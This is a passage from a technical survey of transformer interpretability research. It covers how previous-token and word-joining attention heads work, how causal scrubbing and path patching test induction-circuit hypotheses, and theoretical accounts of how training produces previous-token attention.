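Busigin and Pinter summarise the difference as one to five layers for RoPE models and five to ten for models with learned absolute embeddings. Model size, depth, tokenizer and training data do not separate the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J reaches the threshold for two-piece words in layer 1 and GPT-Neo in layer 5. GPT-J is larger, but size is an unlikely explanation because the much smaller Pythia 410M reaches the threshold by layer 3. Still, three of the six RoPE models belong to one family, and nobody has run this test on models that differ only in position method.

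Busigin and Pinter suggest that RoPE lets a head in layer 1 attend sharply to the preceding position, whereas a model with learned absolute embeddings must first compute relative position over several layers. They say they have not tested this, but it fits the evidence from GPT-2 small, whose most precise previous-token head is in layer 4 and depends on earlier, less precise ones. BLOOM fits less easily, because it uses ALiBi, which also depends on relative distance. However, ALiBi's penalty cannot single out the preceding token, which may be why BLOOM falls so far behind the RoPE models on longer words.

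The explanation does not account for why the transfer in Llama 2 starts in layer 1. A RoPE head can attend to the preceding token in layer 0, yet patching layer 0's attention had no effect. The heads in layer 1 may work better because they read token vectors that the first MLP has already processed, but this is also untested.

The depth results are also relevant to the first-layer heads that Kamoda and colleagues identified from the weights of GPT-2 small, which favour common word pairs. In the larger GPT-2 models, patching the last piece's residual stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, so the information these models have gathered by that point is not enough to determine the word. The early heads may still contribute, because later layers continue to read the original first piece and can override the patch.

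### General heads or word-joining heads

To find out which part of the three heads' computation matters, Busigin and Pinter also patched their queries, keys, values and attention patterns separately. Almost the whole effect came from the values at the first piece. A little algebra shows what this means. Suppose the second piece gives attention a to the first piece, whose value vector is v, and that these become a′ and v′ in the successful run. The first piece's contribution to the head's output then differs between the runs by

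a′v′ − av = a(v′ − v) + (a′ − a)v′

Patching the values tests the first term, and patching the attention pattern tests the difference between a′ and a. The result means that the heads attend about equally to "po" and "err". Attention still matters, because the values would have no effect if a were zero.

A purely positional head would produce this constant pattern. The pairs that share a first piece give further evidence, because head 1.27's outputs in the two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the direction of its output depends almost entirely on the previous token. The similarities for heads 1.24 and 1.28 are lower, at 0.92 and 0.83. Cosine similarity ignores length, so head 1.27 could still write a stronger signal after some pieces than after others.

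The inputs were also too short to show that these are previous-token heads. Each contained only a start marker and two pieces, so the first piece was the only earlier token besides the marker, and a head that spread its attention over the last ten tokens could produce the same result. Both words in every pair are real, so a head that attended back only within real words would have the same pattern in both runs.

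As a control, Busigin and Pinter compared split words with ordinary two-word sequences. They made 1,000 of these sequences and paired those that share the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Two-word sequences have no unsplit version, so for both kinds of input they measured similarity to the final representation of the successful or source run. By this measure, patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for two-word sequences.

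This eightfold difference could arise because the heads attend less to the previous token when the current token starts a new word. Alternatively, the heads might attend to it just as much, but later layers might use the result less because "cat" is already a complete word. Kaplan and colleagues' attention measurements support the first explanation, at least in part. Feucht and colleagues' probes show that information about the previous token also reaches complete words, which the second explanation requires.

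A head could also distinguish the two cases without recognising words. In Llama 2's vocabulary, tokens that start a word carry a space mark and later pieces do not. A head whose queries responded to the missing mark could attend back more strongly from every later piece, including "or" in both "po|or" and "err|or". Position would determine where such a head attends, but how strongly it attends there would depend on the current token.

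Llama 2 7B seems to contain both general previous-token heads and heads specialised for split words. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) estimated how much each attended token contributes to a head's output, using the values as well as the attention weights. They called a head a previous-token head if the preceding token had more than half of the influence in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. A separate group of early heads moved information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones, but mattered little at other tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls these subword joiner heads and traces their discovery to translation models in 2019.

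Ferrando and Voita's general category probably fits head 1.27 best, because its output hardly changes with the second piece. The case is weaker for heads 1.24 and 1.28. Busigin and Pinter studied the same model, so recording the three heads' attention on ordinary text would largely show which kind of head each one is. A general head would attend to the preceding token everywhere, while a head that relies on the space mark would do so mainly at later pieces of a word. A head that recognises words would also distinguish real words from pieces that do not belong together.

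Other interventions confirm that early attention within words matters, but they identify the heads involved less precisely. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on text split into single characters. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers made the original words harder to recover from the residual stream. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also substantially reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while starting the block in later layers reduced accuracy much less. The block covers every distance within a word, as well as each character's attention to itself, so it does not isolate the effect of attention to the previous token.

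### Words that have no single token

Busigin and Pinter's method works only for words that also exist as one token, because it needs the unsplit version for comparison. It therefore excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, which models most often have to rebuild. A tokenizer would normally leave "poor" whole, so the model has had little training on "po|or". Success on such splits suggests a general mechanism, but a model might handle a familiar split such as "north|eastern" differently.

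Kaplan and colleagues tested words that the tokenizer itself splits. They took the residual vector at a word's last token, inserted it into a word-repetition prompt for Llama 2 7B, and checked whether the model produced the whole word. This succeeded for up to 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77% with a vector from at least one layer. The model can therefore store many of these words in a single vector by an early layer. The test does not show which heads put the information there.

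Some evidence suggests that results from isolated words carry over to full sentences. Busigin and Pinter used isolated words to find a direction in Llama 2 7B's residual stream after layer 2 that separates successful from failed splits. The direction ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 91% of the time for new split words placed in Wikipedia sentences. This is a correlation, and they did not repeat the head-patching experiments on words in sentences.

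Busigin and Pinter used only English words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect of unusual splits varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and linked the differences partly to how finely the tokenizer splits each language. Models would depend most on the relays in languages whose words are usually split into many tokens, but no published experiment has traced the heads that join word pieces in those languages.

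## Tests of whether one head does one job

A head labelled "previous-token" may only copy the preceding token, doing so everywhere apart from noise, or it may share this operation with other heads and have other functions as well. In the first case, an explanation of the induction circuit can treat the head's attention as exactly one token back, ignore every other head in its layer, and still account for nearly all of the circuit's benefit. Experiments on small models mostly favour the second case. The heads follow their labels fairly closely, but later heads also use information from other sources.

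### Causal scrubbing of the induction circuit

Variengien tested the name circuit with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers replace the activations of the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out with activations from another text, then check whether the model still behaves the same way. The test can therefore reveal that an explanation is incomplete, which ablating a single head cannot do.

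In 2022, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes, Redwood's researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. This model adds position vectors to the queries and keys but not to the values. The researchers picked out heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. They measured the model's loss, its average prediction error, only after tokens for which induction tends to be helpful. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. A hypothesis is scored by how much of this gap it closes:

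loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

According to the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token vectors, and their keys come from the previous-token head. To test the keys, the researchers cut off every source except the previous-token head, 0.0. They took that head's attention weights from an unrelated text and let it read only the preceding token from the original text. This recovered 79% of the loss. Testing the queries, keys and values together recovered only 35%.

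In similar models, by contrast, Scherlis recovered 99% by giving a previous-token head exact previous-token attention. That experiment did not change the other heads, so they could still supply information about the preceding token. It also used an exact pattern, whereas Redwood's test used real attention weights, including any lapses.

The researchers then refined the hypothesis in five steps. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered for each of the three parts and for all three together.

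| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Head 0.0 and three same-token heads run normally | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Same-token heads attend only to the current token, head 0.0 scrubbed again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
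| As above, with head 0.0's main exceptions included | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The three same-token heads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to all the copies of that word in the text. The values contain no position information, as in the first layer of a RoPE model, so attending to all the copies has the same effect as attending only to the current token. Forcing the three heads to attend only to the current token hardly changed the result for the queries (fifth row), which confirms this.

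Head 0.2 is not a strict identity matcher, however. From "GOP", it also attends to "Democratic" and "Party".

### Where head 0.0 attends instead

Head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern in consistent ways. The tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two pieces, and the head attends from "ve" past both of them to "I". When the preceding token is "a" or "an", the head tends to attend two tokens back. At a full stop, it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself.

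The researchers turned these observations into a simple rule that classifies each position as typical or atypical. Borrowing attention weights only from positions of the same class raised the loss recovered through the keys from 91% to 94%. Running head 0.0 and the same-token heads normally had given 97%, so the rule captures about half of the difference. If the exceptions were random noise, they would not follow such a rule, and putting them in the right places would not help the induction heads.

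Including these exceptions raised the figure for the keys by three percentage points, while including other heads and a longer stretch of text raised it by 12. Most of what the standard account misses in the keys is therefore outside head 0.0's copying of the preceding token.

### The same hypothesis under a stricter measure

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested the standard account on what appears to be the same model. They extended path patching so that a hypothesis can list any number of paths from the input to the output. The listed paths receive the real text, and all others receive an unrelated one. The score is

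proportion explained = 1 − (average absolute change in loss) / (average absolute change with the induction heads fully patched)

Taking absolute values prevents errors from cancelling. Suppose two tokens each have a loss of 1 normally and 3 with the induction heads patched, and a hypothesis gives losses of 0.5 and 1.5. The average loss is still 1, so causal scrubbing's measure gives 100%. The average absolute change is 0.5, compared with 2 when the heads are patched, so the stricter measure gives 75%.

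Such cancellation happens in real text. In a passage that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival", the full model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport". A patched model with weaker induction has a lower loss on "Jazz", although its outputs match the full model's less closely.

The standard account explained 28.2% by this measure over all tokens. The part about the keys explained 53.3%, even with no restrictions on which tokens head 0.0 attended to. The missing 46.7% must therefore come from paths that bypass head 0.0. One likely source is head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens. Including the last three tokens, along with the other first-layer heads, raised the whole account's total to 55.2%.

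The last refinement raised the figure to 73.5% by allowing for a second function of induction head 1.5, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". In parroting, the head raises the probability of certain earlier tokens whether or not the token before them matches. The three-token hypothesis had explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on repeats of less common tokens, where parroting also helps.

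The paper calls head 0.0 "(primarily)" a previous-token head, and its main text says the head attends almost entirely to the preceding token, so the label fits the head's attention well. The more serious error in the standard account is assuming that the induction heads' keys depend on this head alone.

### Three previous-token heads with overlapping connections

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that several previous-token heads did the same job. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences of two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image showing the same character as one of the first two. The model must give the third image's label. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to look back at the earlier images and labels. It reached 99.99% accuracy.

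Three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, attend from a label to the image before it. To trace their connections, Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head active at a time. Removing single first-layer heads then suggested that only head 0.2 mattered much. Keeping a single first-layer head instead revealed more connections:

| Previous-token head | Second-layer heads it can support alone |
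|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The strongest pair, 0.2 and 1.3, reached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Removing a head can miss such connections because the remaining heads may be enough to produce the right answer. Suppose three heads each add 4 to the correct label's logit lead over the other label. Together they give the correct label a probability of 99.999%. Removing one lowers it only to 99.97%, so the answer stays the same and the head looks unimportant, even though that head alone would give 98%.

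Singh and colleagues also tested whether the three heads affect where the second layer attends or what it copies. They removed groups of first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's attention weights or its values at their normal settings.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with normal attention | Accuracy with normal values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

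The three previous-token heads act almost entirely by directing the second layer's attention, while the other five mostly affect what that layer copies. The three therefore have a clear function as a group, though none performs it alone. Accuracy without them is still above 50%, so the second layer can partly rely on other information to find the right label.

This evidence comes from a very simple task, in which every sequence has five tokens and the heads need to attend to the previous token only from the two labels. Singh and colleagues note that attention from an image to the label before it does not reliably develop, so these heads do not attend to the previous token everywhere. Redundancy may also be more complicated in language models. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 4.11 builds on the output of earlier previous-token heads rather than just duplicating them.

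### Specialisation within a type

Two heads with the same label can matter for different kinds of text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied this in a two-layer attention-only model. Their measure estimates how precisely training has fixed a head's weights. If V(t) is the volume of nearby weight settings that change the loss by less than t, the coefficient is

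λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], in the limit as t goes to zero

If the loss rises quadratically in d independent directions, V(t) is proportional to t^(d/2), and λ equals d/2. Directions that do not affect the loss add nothing to λ. A head that has memorised many separate word sequences should therefore have a higher λ than one that follows a simple rule, and Wang and colleagues found this in the second layer. They warn that their estimates may rank heads correctly without giving accurate values.

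The heads' coefficient curves over training fell into groups that matched the heads' types. The two previous-token heads, 0.1 and 0.4, formed one group. Both were still helping to predict common word sequences after 8,500 training steps, so they acquired their final role later.

To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For head 0.1 these were often in proper nouns, and for head 0.4 they were often in dates or runs of spaces. The two heads may specialise in these different contexts, or both may attend to the preceding token everywhere and matter most where the rest of the model is least able to compensate. Recording each head's attention outside its apparent speciality would help to distinguish these explanations.

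The labels are also approximate. Wang and colleagues sorted the affected tokens into patterns, such as repeated text and matching brackets, and named most heads after the most common pattern. A head could therefore be named after a pattern that covered only 30% of its affected tokens, even if 40% remained unexplained. Manual inspection later accounted for most of the unexplained tokens.

Kissane and colleagues looked for multiple functions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction ideally stands for one recognisable feature. They applied the method to the attention outputs of GPT-2 small and found a difference between two induction heads that look redundant. The features from head 5.1 often respond when at least two consecutive tokens match an earlier passage, while those from head 5.5 mainly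 respond to shorter matches.

Head 10.2 seems to have at least two unrelated functions, copying digits and completing web addresses. Removing it raised loss on both tasks much more than removing other heads in its layer did. These examples concern later heads, so they show that one head can have several functions, but not that previous-token heads do.

### Units that cut across heads

If heads are the wrong units, dividing the attention layer another way might give cleaner ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that models store "attention units" in superposition, with more units in a layer than heads. One head can then contain several units, and one unit can span several heads. The paper points to a constructed model in which five units share two heads. It also raises the question of why, even so, a single head usually seems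 to be enough for induction.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that the combined output of a layer's heads is low-rank, meaning that it varies mainly in a limited number of dimensions. This may also make features in the output hard to separate. The paper presents the low-rank structure as a challenge for sparse dictionary methods. A dictionary direction outside those dimensions cannot help to reconstruct the output.

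The most direct evidence about previous-token attention comes from splitting up the weights themselves. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction. Training selects pieces so that only a few are needed for any given text, and so that the output survives even the most damaging removal of the rest. The researchers applied this to a four-layer RoPE model with 67 million parameters. A query piece and a key piece together contribute

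(v_q · xᵢ) (u_qᵀ R u_k) (v_k · xⱼ)

to a head's score. The vectors v_q and v_k determine what each piece reads, u_q and u_k what it writes, and R is the RoPE rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Each piece extends over all the heads in a layer, with a different u for each head.

In layer 1, one query piece matters at 96.7% of tokens and one key piece at 99.8%. In several heads, their contribution is strongest at short distances. If both pieces also respond with roughly constant strength, their contribution depends only on distance, as in the fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues measured. Removing this pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. Several heads in this layer therefore share one mechanism for previous-token attention, although "recent-token attention" would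 be a more accurate name.

Heads that share this mechanism may copy different information. The directions their OV circuits read overlap about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less. The researchers call this evidence weak because the overlaps differ little from chance. A single head can copy only as many dimensions as it has, so several heads attending to the same token can together pass on more about it. In Singh and colleagues' model, by contrast, one previous-token head could often replace another.

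Even here, one query piece serves more than one function. Head 1.1, the model's clearest previous-token head, gives only about 60% of its attention to the preceding token. The query piece that contributes to this attention also works with a second key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In head 1.1 this second pair seems to increase a punctuation mark's attention to itself, while in head 1.4 it draws attention to punctuation many tokens back. A query-key pair is therefore a cleaner unit than a single piece.

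The method has produced less clear units in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested this by showing a language model four texts that activate one unit and a fifth that activates a different unit, then asking which was the odd one out. The language model's accuracy was 37% for units from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

A newer method that ties each piece to a feature in the residual stream scored 68%, 62% and 57%. The comparison covered one matrix per model, none of them a query or key matrix, so it does not directly test previous-token mechanisms. The newer method's pieces can also be coarse. In GPT-2 small's induction head 5.5, it found a piece for "token following a name" but not one for "token after John", which would be closer to what the name circuit requires.

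### How the choice of test affects the answer

Random tokens would rarely include a split apostrophe or the word "a", so head 0.0 in Redwood's model would look more uniform on them than it is. But random tokens do not isolate position completely, as *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows for head 0.3 of another two-layer model. This head attends entirely to the preceding token when given only position vectors, and entirely to the start marker when given only token vectors. When given both, it divides most of its attention between the preceding token and the start marker.

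The same model has a fixed-offset head that attends mostly two tokens back, but less sharply. With position vectors alone, it gives about 59% of its attention to the token two back and 28% to the previous token. Adding the token vectors spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

Small changes to a random-token test can also change its result. If "A B" occurs early in the text and A appears again, this model gives B a probability of 5.5% on average. If the first A takes the start marker's usual place at the very beginning of the text, the probability falls to less than 0.001%. Head 0.3 also fails to attend from the second position to the first when only position vectors are used, though the induction head could be responsible for some of the drop in probability.

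Measuring a head's attention on natural text shows where the head departs from its supposed job, but not how those exceptions affect the model's output. Loss recovered measures that effect, but the result depends on which tokens the researchers include. In Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments, loss recovered is lower across all tokens than across those chosen for induction. Accuracy is the least sensitive measure of a partial loss of information, because it changes only when the model's preferred answer changes.

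Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe another limitation of tests that keep some components and scramble the rest. Suppose three identical heads each produce an answer and the model outputs the majority answer. Keeping any two heads reproduces the output exactly, so a hypothesis that names only two gets a perfect score even though the third does the same work. A high score for a previous-token head therefore shows that the head is enough for the tested behaviour, but other heads may perform the same operation.

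## Theory of how training produces previous-token and parent-token attention

Heads that attend to the preceding token appear in models with different sizes, position encodings and training texts, so some common feature of training must favour them. Researchers have looked for this feature in transformers small enough to prove results about. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces prediction error. In these small models, it leads a first-layer head to attend to the earlier token on which the current token depends most directly. If each token depends on its predecessor, the head becomes a previous-token head.

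### A weight matrix as a list of pairs

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors. Adding the outer product v uᵀ to the matrix stores the pair (u, v), so a memory with several pairs has the form

W = Σₖ αₖ vₖ uₖᵀ

If the vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other, vₖᵀ W uₖ is close to αₖ, and mismatched vectors give a value close to zero.

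For a previous-token head, the QK matrix should pair each position vector with the one before it:

W = Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ, summing over t from 2 to T

The score pᵢᵀ W pⱼ is then about 1 at j = i − 1 and about 0 elsewhere. With 100 visible positions, a score difference of 1 gives the preceding token only 2.7% of the attention, so training must strengthen the stored pairs about ninefold to reach 99%.

Bietti and colleagues used random 128-dimensional vectors for texts of 256 tokens. Only 128 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so mismatched pairs typically score about 0.18 above or below zero. The correct position still scores highest in nearly every case. GPT-2's smooth position vectors are much less suitable for this kind of memory.

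### Trigger tokens and the order of learning

Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on texts that followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor within a text. They chose these successors anew for every text, so general statistics cannot predict them, but an induction circuit can do so from a trigger's second occurrence onwards. Ordinary two-layer transformers predicted them with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer transformers.

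To follow the learning process, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model to one head per layer and froze many of its weights at random values. The induction circuit consisted of three trainable matrices. The first layer's QK matrix controlled previous-token attention, the second layer's QK matrix matched the current token with earlier copies, and the second layer's output matrix turned the attended token into a prediction.

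The model learned the general letter-pair statistics before the full induction circuit. Within the circuit, it had to learn the output matrix first. While the researchers kept that matrix frozen for the first 300 steps, the two QK matrices learned nothing. The second layer's QK matrix was also easier to learn without the first layer's than the first layer's was without the second's. The model therefore tends to learn previous-token attention last, even though it is the first operation when the model runs.

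### How three gradient steps store "one position back"

A simplified case shows where the previous-token pattern comes from. A text contains one trigger, which occurs once in the middle and again at the end, and the model must predict the trigger's successor. All attention starts out uniform. Bietti and colleagues take one gradient step on each matrix in turn:

1. The second layer's output is an average over the whole text. The correct answer always occurs somewhere in that text, while other tokens may not, so the output matrix learns to predict the tokens it receives.
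2. The first layer's output at each position is an average of the tokens so far. At the successor's position, this average includes the trigger. The second layer's QK matrix therefore learns to attend from the final trigger to positions whose average contains the trigger.
3. Every position after the first trigger contains some trace of it, so the prediction is still close to a guess. It would improve if the trace were stronger at the successor's position. The trigger is exactly one position before the successor, so the first layer's QK matrix learns to attend one position back.

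Let P(i − 1) be the probability that the trigger first occurs at position i − 1. The third step changes the score that position i gives to position j by approximately

Δs(i, j) ≈ (C / i) · P(i − 1) · ([j = i − 1] − 1/i)

The bracket [j = i − 1] is 1 when j is the position just before i and 0 otherwise, and C combines the step size with the strength of the two memories already learned. A text whose first trigger is at position 30 helps store only the pair "31 attends to 30". The general rule is the sum of many such pairs, from texts with triggers in different places.

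The factor 1/i arises because attention starts out uniform, so each of the i visible positions gets a share of 1/i. For equal values of P, position 200 receives a tenth of the update that position 20 receives. In the experiments, the model learned the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to a second cause: triggers usually first appear early in a text, and one appearance is enough for the circuit to work.

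### Parent tokens and statistical dependence

A trigger with a fixed successor is an extreme case of one token depending on another. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove a more general result. In their sequences, a position may have a parent, an earlier position that determines the probabilities for its token. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change. A model can therefore learn where each token's parent is during training, but it has to infer which tokens tend to follow which from the sequence. The model's task is to predict the token after the last one.

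If every position's parent is the position before it, the sequence is a Markov chain, and the solution is a previous-token head followed by an induction head. If only the even positions have parents, the sequence consists of separate pairs, and the first-layer head needs to attend to the previous token only from even positions. The heads that Singh and colleagues describe, which attend from labels to the images before them, resemble this second case.

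At the start of training, the first layer attends evenly to all visible tokens and the second layer has a slight preference for matching tokens. Suppose position i now attends a little more to position j. If the token at j is the same as the last token in the sequence, the second layer attends a little more to i, which makes the model predict the token at i more strongly. This helps if that token is more likely than usual to follow the token at j. The gradient contains exactly this comparison:

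g(i, j) = E[π(sᵢ | sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, π(b | a) is the probability of token b when its parent is a, and μ(b) is the overall frequency of b.

When j is the parent of i, g(i, j) equals the chi-squared dependence between the two tokens. For a given set of probabilities, this is

χ²(i, j) = Σ P(a, b)² / (P(a) P(b)) − 1, summing over all pairs of tokens a and b

χ² is zero for independent tokens and grows as one token reveals more about the other. For any earlier position j other than the parent, g(i, j) is at most the average of χ²(i, j) and the parent's χ².

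By the data processing inequality, if A is connected to C only through B, then A cannot carry more information about C than B does. Every earlier token is connected to token i only through i's parent, so none can have a larger χ²(i, j) than the parent. Under Nichani and colleagues' assumptions, the parent's g is strictly the largest.

The gradient changes each score at a rate proportional to

A(i, j) · (g(i, j) − Σₘ A(i, m) g(i, m))

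Scores rise for positions whose g is above the current weighted average. The first factor adds to the parent's lead, because scores change faster for positions that already receive more attention. Nichani and colleagues prove that the parent ends up with all but at most a constant multiple of 1/T of the attention, where T is the sequence length. Positions without a parent have g = 0 everywhere, so they keep attending almost evenly to everything before them.

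They also trained two-layer models in which the other parts of the attention matrices could change too. In the first layer, the position–position part still came to match the map of parents, while the other parts stayed small.

### A chain with two states

Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each token differs from the one before with probability 0.1. Adjacent tokens are 00 or 11 with probability 0.45 each, and 01 or 10 with probability 0.05 each. If they were independent, every pair would have probability 0.25. The dependence at lag 1 is therefore

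(2 · 0.45² + 2 · 0.05²) / 0.25 − 1 = 0.64

The correlation between tokens at lag k is 0.8ᵏ, and the dependence is the square of the correlation, or 0.41 at lag 2 and 0.26 at lag 3. Of the candidate tokens, the preceding one has the strongest dependence, as the data processing inequality requires.

The gradient score g falls more slowly. The example also shows why the probabilities must vary between sequences. The table compares training on this chain alone with training on an equal mix of two chains with flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

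| Attended token | Dependence χ² | g, one chain | g, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One back | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two back | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Three back | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With one chain, the current token has the highest score, so the gradient would not produce a previous-token head. This happens because a model can use a simpler strategy. If tokens usually repeat, it can find copies of the last token and predict that token again, without looking at what followed the copies. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, averaged over all sequences, every token is equally likely to follow every other. The mix of chains satisfies this assumption, so the current token loses its advantage.

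At the fourth position of a mixed sequence, the first update raises the preceding token's score about 2.6 times as much as the score of the token three back, and lowers the scores of the other two tokens. As attention to the preceding token grows, the weighted average of g passes 0.41, and the score of the token three back starts to fall too.

Without a causal mask, the following token would have the same dependence of 0.64 as the preceding token. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that BERT, which has no causal mask, has about as many next-token heads as previous-token heads, although BERT also trains on a different task.

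The theorem applies to any parent position, so training on sequences where each token depends on the one three positions back would produce a head with an offset of three. Natural language has many long-distance dependencies, but their length varies from sentence to sentence, which may be why surveys find few heads with longer fixed offsets.

### Learning with absolute and relative positions

Bietti and colleagues' model has to learn a separate pair for each position. Wang and Sato compared that model with a version that uses relative positions, where each key contains a vector for its distance from the current token. The query contains only the current token's vector, so the head stores pairs of the form "from this token, attend one back". Examples from every position strengthen the same pairs.

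| | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| What the head stores | Position i attends to i − 1 | Token k attends one back |
| Number of pairs | One per position | One per vocabulary entry |
| Where learning can fail | Late positions | Tokens missing from training |

In their experiments, the absolute model failed to learn most of the pairs beyond position 128, even though its training texts were 256 tokens long. The relative model learned more than 90% of its pairs. If a trigger first occurs after position 128, the absolute model may therefore fail to connect it with the token after it, which would leave the induction head with nothing to match.

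In a second test, the models were trained on texts of 128 tokens and tested on texts of 256. The absolute model's score for attention to the preceding token was 0.55 over the first 128 positions and 0.20 over the full length, while the relative model scored 0.95 and 0.93. Some of the absolute model's decline is unavoidable because it had no training on the later positions. Its failure in the first experiment is more informative because the positions tested there did occur in training.

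Absolute positions work better for tokens that never occurred in training. The relative head has no stored pair for such a token, but the absolute head works without one because its attention does not depend on the token's identity.

Neither weakness necessarily carries over to large models. Wang and Sato note that real language models do not lose the ability to use patterns late in a text. In GPT-2, smooth position vectors may help, because an update at one position also affects its neighbours. The relative model's problem with new tokens depends on token vectors being nearly perpendicular. But Cheng and colleagues found that in Gemma and Llama, all token vectors share a component that some positional heads use, so these heads could work for rare tokens too.

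### Training all the parts together

Bietti and colleagues' proof fixes the order of the three steps in advance, whereas *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the order for a model whose parts all train together. Each sequence contains N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item, whose label the model must give. An item and its label have related position vectors, which a head can use to connect them.

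The researchers prove that if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, just three of these directions accounted for the induction circuit. A model restricted to those three directions learned slightly faster than the full model.

| Order | What the model learns | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | To output the label that the second layer retrieves | Proportional to N |
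| Second | To match the final item with the item information at each label | Proportional to N² |
| Third | To attend from each label to the preceding item | Proportional to N² |

The order follows from how much useful signal is available at the start. An untrained second layer averages the whole sequence, so the correct label makes up roughly 1/(2N) of the average, which is enough to start training the output. Matching also relies on an untrained first layer, which shrinks its signal by another factor of about N. Once the output and matching work, the gradient for previous-item attention becomes strong and the attention forms quickly.

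Matching can begin before previous-item attention exists because the causal mask already provides a weak version of it. Under uniform attention, the tenth label gives 1/20 of its attention to the tenth item, while the eleventh label gives that item only 1/22. Each item's own label therefore carries a stronger trace of it than any other label does.

Doubling the number of pairs should make the whole circuit take about four times as long to form, and simulations matched this scaling. The proof of the order and the times assumes that only the three directions can change and that the question is always about the last pair.

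Nichani and colleagues chose to train the first layer before the second, so the order in their model doesn't contradict this one. Their model also starts with a correct output connection and a weak preference for matching tokens, the two things that the other models learn first. Their result explains which position the first layer learns to attend to, but it provides no evidence about when a normally trained model learns this.

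### Learning a distance penalty

A different proof, by Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, uses a distance penalty like ALiBi's but lets training set its slope p. The first layer cannot attend to the current token, so in a long text the preceding token receives a share of

1 − exp(−p)

This share is 63% for p = 1 and 99% for p = 4.6. Training the first layer alone makes p grow without limit, so the head approaches perfect previous-token attention.

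A distance penalty alone always favours the current token, so excluding that token removes the hardest part of the problem. Standard ALiBi includes the current token and uses fixed slopes, so models that use it cannot learn a previous-token head this way.

After the first layer is trained, Wang and colleagues train the second on two tasks at once. The first task is to copy the token two positions before the last one, which the model can do by combining two one-step shifts. The second is induction. The model quickly learns most of the first task but makes almost no progress on induction for a long time, then learns it suddenly. For long sequences, this delay grows in proportion to their length.

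Part of the delay occurs because a match between two tokens depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, whereas a distance penalty depends on a single weight. When the query and key weights are both tiny, changing one has little effect, so they grow slowly at first and then exponentially. In this model, previous-token attention is complete before the delay begins, so the sudden improvement comes entirely from the second layer. Sudden learning of induction is therefore not evidence that a previous-token head has just formed.

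### Toy experiments on copying the preceding token

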